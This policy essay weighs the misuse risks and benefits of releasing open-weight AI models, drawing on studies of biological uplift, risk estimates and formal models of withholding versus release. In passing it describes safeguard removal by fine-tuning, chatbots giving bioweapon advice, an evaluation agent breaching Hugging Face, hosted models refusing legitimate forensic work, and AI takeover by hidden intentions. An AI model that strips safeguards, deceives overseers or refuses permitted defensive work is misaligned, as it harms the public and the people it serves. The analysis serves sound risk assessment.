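*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to assess the misuse risk that a release adds. The analyst first names a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then establishes how much risk exists without open models and how well current defences deal with it, and only after that judges how much risk open models add. Finally, the analyst considers how easily people could defend against the added risk and states the assumptions behind the answer.

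Kapoor and colleagues found very different levels of added risk in two of their examples. Hackers already had automated tools for finding flaws in software, and companies used similar tools to find and fix the flaws first. The researchers knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models for this, so they judged the added risk to be low. Making fake sexual images of real people, however, used to take some skill with Photoshop. The added risk there was considerable, because open image models let people without that skill make the images in large numbers on an ordinary laptop, and victims have few good defences.

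Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six might still be right, but none showed that open models had increased the risk. The low rating for software flaws dates from early 2024. AISI's tests show that open models have become much better at hacking since then, so the rating is weak evidence about the risk from a model like Kimi K3.

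Closed models are also part of the baseline, and their safeguards sometimes fail. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) retells a New York Times report in which experts got detailed answers about weaponising pathogens from several widely available chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. An open model that gives the same answers adds little if the companies are right. If they are wrong, closed models already posed some of the danger, though their developers can still tighten the safeguards.

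### When a similar open model is already available

The American startup Reflection AI unveiled its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve other open models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 per cent, the highest of the thirteen. The median expert biologist scored below 31 per cent on questions from the same test. But another open model, GLM-5.2, scored 60.7 per cent and three more scored 60, so Beam added almost nothing to the knowledge of this kind that the public could already download. Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological risk "Limited", a rating it defines by comparison with similar open models.

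This reasoning is sound for one release but can fail over a series. Suppose developers publish any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. After twenty releases, the chance could be 2 points higher even though every developer followed the rule. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave a similar warning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* when OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss, and recommended that developers also consider the absolute risk. Two developers who finish equally dangerous models in the same week could each treat the other's model as the substitute and conclude that their own release adds nothing.

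An existing open model also reduces the benefits of releasing a similar one. If a bank can already run Kimi K3 on its own machines, Beam helps it only by being better, cheaper or easier to run. Beam has 501 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so more organisations can afford the hardware to run it, including some that might misuse it. Scores on a knowledge test don't measure this difference in who can run the models.

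### What users, researchers and defenders gain

Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to encourage new products, speed up science, make models easier to inspect, reduce dependence on a few suppliers and let more people decide how AI should behave. They argue for these benefits but don't measure them. Hosted access also provides part of each benefit.

Lower prices are probably the easiest benefit to measure, but it is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from openness. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* describes Chinese open models as cheaper than their American competitors, without giving prices. Closed models earn several times as much per unit of use as open ones, but some of that gap reflects quality, because customers pay extra for the best models. A developer could also sell hosted access cheaply without publishing anything.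 Competition between hosts could lower prices further, but most hosts of Kimi K3 started at Moonshot's price.

Privacy matters most to organisations that cannot send their data to another company. Kapoor and colleagues mention healthcare and finance, where confidentiality rules may make a local model the only option. A firm that is free to use a hosted service gains much less. Scott Alexander gives a broader reason to value local control in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He considers open weights the only way for users to truly own an AI, and thinks this could decide whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs".

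To repeat each other's experiments, researchers need a model that stays the same, but companies regularly retire closed models. A developer's safeguards also make some research difficult. Kapoor and colleagues cite a simulation of online behavior that includes abusive posts, which most closed models would refuse to write. But researchers can't answer some questions from the weights alone, such as whether a model exaggerates the biases in its training data.

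Open models can help with defence too. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that check messages against rules the user writes. A video game forum could use them to find posts about cheating without sending its members' messages to another company. Kapoor and colleagues cite research in which language models helped a popular security tool test more of a program's code. These examples show that defenders can use such models. To know what openness adds, we would need to compare these uses with what the same defenders could do with hosted models.

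### What an attacker could make of the model

A developer can't recall a published model or stop users from removing its safeguards. It usually can't see how they use the model, although companies that host it for others can still watch for misuse. In Reflection's tests, its open model Beam refused 64.6 per cent of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the twelve other open models refused at most 35.9 per cent. Beam's higher refusal rate may deter casual misuse, but a determined attacker would alter the model to remove its safeguards.

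Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested altered versions of it. One refused almost nothing and was about as capable as the original. They trained other versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker would have skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time.

The biology version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. On outside tests, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model. The hacking version failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025),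 the company's safety advisers agreed that the model did not reach High, and OpenAI published it.

OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but its method was stricter than counting refusals. Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open models the same training in dangerous capabilities, so their comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High capability threshold if progress kept its pace.

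### What novices managed in a laboratory

A model that answers questions well may still be of little use in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, run in the summer of 2025, that gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn procedures involved in producing a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models were closed, but the developers' safety filters were switched off, which made them more like open models.

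Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent) and on average got further through the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

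Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of participants to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

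Whether newer models would help novices more depends on why the trial's participants failed. If they mainly lacked hands-on skill, a better chatbot may not help much. But SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models should make fewer mistakes. Since open models now trail closed ones by about four months, the best open models in late 2026 are probably more capable than any model used in the trial.

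The effect is already larger on tasks done on paper or a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores from a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. Experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, novices with AI averaged 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. Even allowing for differences between the models, the novices seem to have got much less out of AI than it could offer.

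Reflection also ran a trial of whether Beam would help novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3 did. This is the right comparison for a marginal analysis, but the trial had only 20 participants and no laboratory work, and Reflection says the result was not statistically significant.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh the deaths that releasing such models could cause against the benefits. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt considered what would happen if developers released the weights of models that could give this help.

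He estimated about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average, compared with a world where nobody publishes such models and the closed ones have good safeguards. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people.

Expected deaths per year = added yearly chance of a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

Greenblatt puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, but 0.1 per cent of 30 million is only 30,000. Reaching 100,000 would take an added chance of about 0.33 per cent a year, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. Smaller attacks or pandemics worse than COVID-19 could account for some of the difference, but he doesn't break the total down.

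He then values each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to account for the economic damage of a pandemic. The table applies his method to several probabilities, using world output of about $100 trillion a year.

| Added chance of a pandemic each year | Expected deaths per year | Yearly cost | Gain in world output needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 | $3 billion to $30 billion | 0.003% to 0.03% |
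| 0.1% | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 0.33% | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% |
| 1% | 300,000 | $300 billion to $3 trillion | 0.3% to 3% |

Greenblatt doubts that publishing a model raises output by 0.1 to 1 per cent compared with only selling hosted access to it. If nothing else were at stake, he would consider release harmful.

He accepts this downside because he is more worried about AI taking control from humans, which he thinks has roughly a 30 per cent chance. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people on average. Open models could reduce this danger by letting outside safety researchers retrain them and study their internal workings, and by showing the public what AI can do. He thinks public awareness would also make it harder for people to carry out a coup using AI.

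Greenblatt doesn't say how large a reduction he expects, but a very small one would offset the deaths that open models might cause. If they killed 100,000 people a year for five years, the total would be 500,000, or about 0.006 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. Release would then break even if it lowered the expected share of people killed from 20 per cent to about 19.994 per cent. If it raised that share by the same amount, it would double the total harm. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models may help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably bad. His conclusion therefore depends on whether release raises or lowers the expected share of people killed, which nobody has measured.

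This helps explain why he campaigns for neither side. He won't promote releases that impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he would consider it aggressive for a company to make such a release on its own authority. But he thinks people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against releases that probably reduce that risk, especially since doing so would mean a damaging fight with the many supporters of open models. He would rather press companies to test their models properly, tell the truth about the dangers and keep their safety promises.

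His view changes for more capable models. He thinks release will probably be bad once models can survive and copy themselves without human help, or can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. He is less certain about models that significantly speed up research into new biological weapons, but leans against releasing them too. He would also object to a release that revealed major advances in AI methods that the other leading developers didn't know. Even in these cases, he isn't sure campaigning against release would be useful, because he expects most companies and governments to keep such models private anyway.

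### Is the estimate too high or too low?

The figure of 100,000 deaths may be too high, partly because an attack has to succeed at every step. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that someone with a 50 per cent chance of completing each of seven steps has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing them all, and that AI helps with only some of the steps.

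But a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt would be more than enough to produce Greenblatt's figure, an added pandemic risk of 0.33 per cent a year. If each of the seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, an attempt has a 1 in 128 chance, and one extra attempt every two years or so would add that much risk. If each step has a 30 per cent chance, the odds fall to about 1 in 4,600, and it would take about fifteen extra attempts a year. Reasonable people could defend either chance per step. Most successful attacks also would not start a pandemic, because many biological agents don't spread from person to person.

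Few people seem to attempt such attacks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who works on long-term risks to humanity, says the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Replying to a similar comment, Greenblatt said that his probability estimates are low enough to require only a few slightly competent attempts, and that publicity after an early attack could inspire others. The Transformer article also quotes Amodei's fear that only a lack of ability holds many malicious people back. If he is right, the number of past attacks is a poor guide to how many people would try with better tools.

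One commenter also questioned the benefits, saying that safety researchers had barely used the full-sized DeepSeek models and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping the large ones private. Greenblatt answered that some researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to bigger ones, but he agreed that the benefit was very uncertain. He had also noted that the benefit would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

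The estimate of 100,000 deaths also covers all such releases together. If one of the open models available in late 2026 already gives amateurs this much help, publishing another similar one adds only a small part of those deaths and of the benefit to safety research.

Greenblatt thinks that removing virology data before training might cut the risk from an open model by a factor of two or three. But OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data for gpt-oss and found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores, though removing the data entirely might work better. Greenblatt thinks stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA would help more and could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs. The United States has since introduced new rules on such orders, which drew "tempered praise from biosecurity experts", according to Homeland Security News Wire.

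### Attack and defence

The technology companies that signed July's letter in favour of open weights argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei replied for Anthropic that the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

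The argument for defenders is stronger in cybersecurity, where a company can use the same model as its attackers to find weaknesses in its own code before they do. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders know their own systems better than outsiders do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, objects that an attacker needs only one weakness while defenders must protect everything, and that defenders can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them in their most important systems. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards expecting an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

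The harm a release adds depends heavily on how long a defence takes to prepare. Suppose the best closed models gain a dangerous ability four months before open ones do, and defenders can use the closed models during that time. A software fix that takes one month would be ready three months before open models gain the ability, but a vaccine that takes two years would arrive twenty months after. Defenders who can use closed models don't need open weights to prepare, so openness matters most for those whom the closed developers won't serve or who can't share their data.

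Some biological defences can be in place before an attack. DNA suppliers can screen orders now, and Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for outbreaks that have already begun rather than attacks that such checks could prevent.

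Amodei wants mandatory safety tests, for open and closed models alike, to determine which are dangerous. Tests would be better than assumptions, but they may leave much uncertain. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

### Would small disasters come first?

Alexander is also worried about misuse, but he doesn't think opponents of open weights should use their influence to seek a ban now. He thinks the public resists preparing for disasters, then reacts strongly, often too strongly, after one happens. He therefore argues that people should push for early action only against dangers that would give no warning. He counts takeover by a superintelligent AI among these, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could succeed.

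Alexander expects misuse by criminals to start small. Hackers using open models might cause billions of dollars in damage, but governments would respond long before the internet collapsed. Most biological attacks by people outside governments kill nobody. AI should make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one. He thinks even that would make a government panic and ban open models.

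As he admits, the strongest objection is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the first doubling and the thousandfold increase. The size of this problem depends on how often attacks occur and how long the interval lasts. If attempts happen at random, then:

Chance of no warning = e^(−attempts per year × years in the interval)

Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if each takes four months. With one AI-assisted attempt a year, the chance of no warning during that time would be 5 per cent. With one attempt every five years, it would be 55 per cent, rising to 86 per cent if each doubling took only a month. These rates are illustrative. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

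A warning is useful only if governments can still act on it. Suppose a developer publishes a model in January that could help someone kill thousands, and in March an AI-assisted attack kills two people. Legislators could stop the next release, but the January model would remain in circulation. Alexander's strategy therefore works only if the models available when the first small attack happens are too weak to help anyone carry out a large one.

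## Whom withholding delays: a formal comparison of release policies

Developers usually withhold a dangerous model to gain time, but withholding doesn't delay everyone equally. A state's hackers may be able to steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software probably can't do either. If attackers get the same capability another way before defenders do, withholding may delay defenders more than attackers.

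*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses this worry in formulas. Its inputs are illustrative, so the results can't settle whether a developer should publish any real model. But the formulas show which facts an argument about delay depends on, and they can account for the harm of keeping a powerful system under one company's control.

### Four policies and three groups

Commey supposes that a laboratory has already built a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and compares four policies:

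- Controlled access: the laboratory keeps the weights private and offers hosted or vetted access.
- Early access: selected defenders get the model first, and the laboratory publishes the weights, with safeguards, after a set time.
- Safeguarded open weights: the laboratory publishes the weights at once, with its default safeguards in place.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the laboratory publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards.

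If the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, but opportunistic adversaries mostly can't, so they do harm mainly when a powerful model is easy to get. The defenders are a scattered group of software maintainers, companies and other organisations.

Commey assumes that under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant yearly rate for each group. That rate is the sum of the rates for theft, rivals' releases, independent development and every other route. The average wait in years is 1 divided by the rate. In Commey's baseline, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

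Defenders may need a substitute because controlled access can fail even legitimate customers. Commey describes one such case. In July 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. One incident doesn't show how often hosted models fail defenders, and Hugging Face didn't name the providers.

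### How much access each group loses

To compare the delays, Commey adds up the time that each group has the capability, counting later time for less. With a discount rate of ρ, access that begins after T years and never ends is worth e^(−ρT) ÷ ρ. T is random, and if substitutes arrive at a rate of λ, the average value of e^(−ρT) is λ ÷ (λ + ρ). A group's expected discounted access is therefore:

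A = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

The baseline discount rate is 0.35 a year, which gives:

Adversaries' access = 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30) ≈ 2.09

Defenders' access = 0.70 ÷ (0.35 × 1.05) ≈ 1.90

Immediate release would give both groups access of 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86. Withholding therefore reduces adversaries' access by 27 per cent and defenders' by 33 per cent. The group that finds substitutes at the higher rate loses less access on average, although at these rates defenders would still find a substitute first about 42 per cent of the time.

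The size of the gap depends on the discount rate, and 35 per cent a year is very high. At 5 per cent, adversaries would have 19.0 and defenders 18.7, a difference of less than 2 per cent. The gap shrinks because a few months' delay matters little to someone thinking decades ahead.

A large advantage for adversaries under withholding would not by itself justify release, because release also gives adversaries more access. At the baseline, release adds 0.95 years to defenders' access and 0.77 years to adversaries'. If a year of adversary access causes more than about 1.24 times the harm that a year of defender access prevents, release does net harm. It also gives opportunistic adversaries a capability they had almost no other way to get, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

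In an example from Commey, the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, but without its release adversaries would find substitutes four times as fast (at a rate of 2 a year, against 0.5). After a year, release has still added more expected capability for adversaries (0.68 units) than for defenders (0.61).

Defenders may also be the faster group, for instance if most of them are large banks that can easily pass vetting. With a rate of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders after a year, assuming the model is equally useful to both.

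### When faster adversaries tip the balance

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less withholding achieves. Commey uses a simplified version of the analysis to find the speed at which release becomes the better choice.

Let H be the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. Let N be the net value of everything else that release changes, which means the added benefits to users and defenders minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. If the laboratory withholds the model, adversaries eventually find substitutes and still do a share of the harm, equal to λ ÷ (λ + ρ). In fewer symbols than Commey uses, the comparison is:

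Advantage of release = N − H × ρ ÷ (λ + ρ)

Release and withholding are equally good when:

λ = ρ × (H − N) ÷ N

This threshold exists only if 0 < N < H. The table shows the results for H = 10, ρ = 0.35 and illustrative values of N.

| Net value of release's other effects (N) | When release is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 12 | Always |
| 6 | If adversaries would find a substitute within 4.3 years on average |
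| 1 | If adversaries would find a substitute within 3.8 months on average |
| −1 | Never |

In the last row, opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh the benefits to everyone else, so withholding is better even if every sophisticated adversary already has an equivalent model. In the first row, the other benefits are so large that release is worthwhile even if adversaries could never have found a substitute.

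If the only sophisticated adversary is a government that already has a comparable model, withholding takes nothing away from that government, and N alone determines the choice. Commey thinks N is larger when many independent defenders use the model, since each knows different code and systems. People who download the model but never use it for defence don't add to N in this way.

### A head start for defenders

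Early access is meant to help defenders before attackers can use the same model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls the general approach "differential access", and describes a hypothetical developer that gives vetted researchers an AI agent for finding flaws in open-source software before releasing the agent more widely. The software industry has long handled individual flaws similarly. People who discover one usually tell the software's maker first and wait 90 days before telling the public.

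A head start helps only if defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and early access lasts τ years, then:

Chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries given unlimited time, and the bracketed term is the chance that either side finishes before early access ends.

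In Commey's example of a failed head start, defenders take two years on average to deploy and adversaries take three months to find a substitute. A one-year window then succeeds 11 per cent of the time. Extending it barely helps, because even an unlimited window would succeed only one time in nine (11.1 per cent). The table compares this with other one-year windows.

| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Chance that a one-year window succeeds |
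|---|---|---|
| 5 months (baseline) | 13 months (baseline) | 70% |
| 5 months | 6 months | 55% |
| 2 years | 13 months | 26% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 11% |

Anthropic tried early access in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners its model Claude Mythos Preview before any public release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing the model.

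Fixes to other people's software came much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8 per cent. Two months later, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) put the count at 217. These figures make the project look worse than it was. Mozilla alone reported more than 217 fixes, so the count must leave out much of what partners fixed in their own code. Most of the findings also hadn't reached Anthropic's public disclosure ledger.

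Even among the 2,736 findings in the ledger, only about 7 per cent had a fix after five months. Commey's baseline speed would have given defenders about a 65 per cent chance of deploying their protection by then. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic reported many of the flaws well after the project began, but it suggests that the baseline is too fast for software that volunteers maintain. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the patches.

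It is also unclear how much of a lead the partners had. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let outsiders check. If Mythos is no better, attackers could have used other models to find many of the same flaws. But in AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated network attacks, so the partners probably had some advantage in more complicated work.

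### Why another analysis favours early access

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same decision as a contest over individual software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and distribute a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker can also study the patch to learn what the flaw was. Each side's chance of completing a step in a given week depends on which AI model it has.

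If both sides always have the same model, better models don't help the defender much. Moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview made attacks about a quarter more frequent and left the defender's losses almost unchanged. When the defender got Mythos Preview 24 weeks before the attacker, attacks fell back to about their original frequency. Landolt and colleagues randomly varied their estimates of each model's abilities, and early access for the defender was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of the trials.

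That is a much stronger endorsement than Commey gives, mainly because the attacker in that model can't find a substitute and has to use the previous generation of AI until the laboratory releases the new one. At Commey's baseline rate, an adversary would have a 35 per cent chance of finding a substitute during those 24 weeks, or 60 per cent if the average wait for a substitute were six months.

Other choices also make the 24-week figure uncertain. A panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the models' abilities. Landolt and colleagues had to assume how much the laboratory loses from delay, and they chose a value from the range in which a limited window is best. The best window was only 12 weeks when the two sides contested one flaw instead of two.

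They seem right in their main point, that defenders need better tools than attackers have, not just better tools than before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. It predicts that the biggest investors in computing power will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives society some time to prepare. But it says that AI-based defences will work only if the defending model is far enough ahead of the model that has become widely available.

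In an extension of Commey's analysis, everyone receives the weights on the same day but needs time to put them to use. Immediate safeguarded release then beats early access only when defenders do this faster than sophisticated adversaries. That condition may not hold for Kimi K3, because Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which a criminal group or state agency may be able to obtain sooner than a small hospital can.

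Both analyses mainly concern software, where defenders can often produce a fix within weeks. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against assuming that publishing AI research favours defenders just because publishing a software flaw often does.

### Results from 2,048 combinations of assumptions

Commey's full comparison scores each policy on overall welfare and assumes that harm grows disproportionately as adversaries get further ahead of defenders. At the baseline, early access scores highest by a narrow margin, with a window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the analysis allows.

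Because the baseline is illustrative, Commey also found the best policy for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread across chosen ranges.

| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Early access | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

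Treating the 43.6 per cent share as the chance that safeguarded release is right would assume that all the tested combinations are equally likely, and there is no evidence for that. The shares also change with the ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3 per cent when they are wide, where it almost ties with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent.

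To show which inputs make a difference, the next table gives how often controlled access is best when each input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| How fast adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time loss from controlled systems | 25.8% | 12.7% |

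In Commey's model, opportunistic misuse and the benefits of access each matter more than the relative speed of adversaries and defenders. This weakens any argument for release that rests mainly on whom withholding delays, although the results depend on how wide a range Commey chose for each input.

### Where concentration of power enters

The effects of concentration of power can enter the comparison in two places, though none of the inputs has that name. One is the yearly benefits of each policy, which Commey defines broadly enough to include competition and local control. These benefits can be negative if a policy leads to surveillance or leaves people dependent on one supplier. The other is a one-time loss from controlled systems, which covers events such as political capture of the provider or a failure that affects all its customers at once.

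The baseline assigns safeguarded open weights a loss of 0.38 because nobody can recall them, but it sets the loss from controlled systems at zero. In effect, only openness causes irreversible losses in the baseline. Across the 2,048 combinations, the loss from controlled systems varies from 0 to 0.65, and controlled access is best in 25.8 per cent of cases at the lowest value and 12.7 per cent at the highest.

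The loss also applies to early access, since the laboratory controls the model until the window ends. Under Commey's formula, the baseline window of 1.72 years incurs about 45 per cent of the full loss. A loss of only 0.1 would therefore erase that window's small advantage over immediate safeguarded release, though a shorter window might still do slightly better.

People who fear a permanent seizure of power may want to assign a far larger loss than 0.65, Commey's maximum. Suppose exclusive control adds a 1 per cent chance of political capture, which would mean a loss of 50 units. The expected loss is then 0.5, which is within Commey's range. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 2.5, almost four times the maximum. But release could also concentrate power, for example by giving an autocrat a model that he couldn't otherwise get, and that loss would count against the open policies.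 The formulas can be used under either assumption about whether openness spreads power, but they can't be used to determine which is correct.

The high discount rate also makes permanent rule look less serious. At 35 per cent a year, a harm that continues forever counts as less than three years of that harm, compared with twenty years at 5 per cent. Commey keeps the discount rate fixed in all 2,048 combinations. An analyst can avoid this discounting by entering permanent rule as a large one-time loss, but would first have to decide the size of that loss.

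Commey also points out that the laboratory has a stake in the decision. It earns subscription revenue and collects data from controlled access whether or not the restriction improves anyone's security, so it may withhold more than is good for society. A company that gains by undercutting a competitor may publish too much, because other people suffer the harm from misuse.

### Assumptions that tilt the result

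Commey says the available evidence doesn't show how fast either group finds substitutes. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. That estimate measures the gap between release dates and doesn't show how long a particular criminal group or hospital would need to get a suitable model working. But it suggests that the baseline waits of 13 and 17 months may be too long for groups that can run the leading open models.

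Commey also assumes that the two groups find their substitutes independently, but a new open-weight release may give adversaries and defenders a substitute on the same day. If such releases account for 0.5 of each group's yearly rate, and the remaining 0.45 for adversaries and 0.20 for defenders comes from their own efforts, each group's average wait and discounted access stay the same. But the discounted time during which adversaries have a substitute and defenders don't falls from about 0.45 years to 0.29. Because this is the most harmful situation in Commey's analysis, assuming independence makes withholding look worse than it should.

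The treatment of opportunistic adversaries makes withholding look better. In the baseline, their misuse under controlled access is 4 per cent of what it would be after a minimally restricted release. But if a rival publishes a comparable model, opportunistic adversaries can use that model too. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models without offering a governed alternative may reduce visibility without reducing risk proportionately.

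Safeguards may also be less effective than Commey assumes. In the baseline, they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse of a published model because casual users lack the skill to remove them. But one skilled person could remove the safeguards and post the altered copy for anyone to use. The advantage of safeguarded over minimally restricted weights might then shrink soon after release.

Commey's most important omission is the race between developers. The analysis starts with a finished model and considers only the results of releasing or withholding it. If publishing that model helped rivals finish a more dangerous one six months sooner, the calculation would leave out the effects of the earlier arrival. Gan models that race, as do Mladenovic and colleagues. An analyst could add the race's effects to Commey's formulas as another harm or benefit of release, but even their sign would depend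 on whether the other laboratories published too.

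## Irreversible choices, waiting, and the options between open and closed

The laboratory in Commey's analysis chooses a policy once and keeps to it. A real developer that withholds a model can reconsider later, but it cannot undo a release. Economists worked out in the 1970s how a decision should change when only one of the options can be reversed.

### Why release has to beat waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers when to develop a natural area if nobody can undo the development or be sure of its consequences. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Officials could postpone the road and still build it later, but they could not restore the forests after building it.

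Henry showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Their calculation leaves out the chance to learn more before committing. An irreversible act therefore has to be better than waiting, which is a stricter test than having a positive expected value. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) says that investors should commit only when they would lose more by delaying than the expected value of the information that delay brings.

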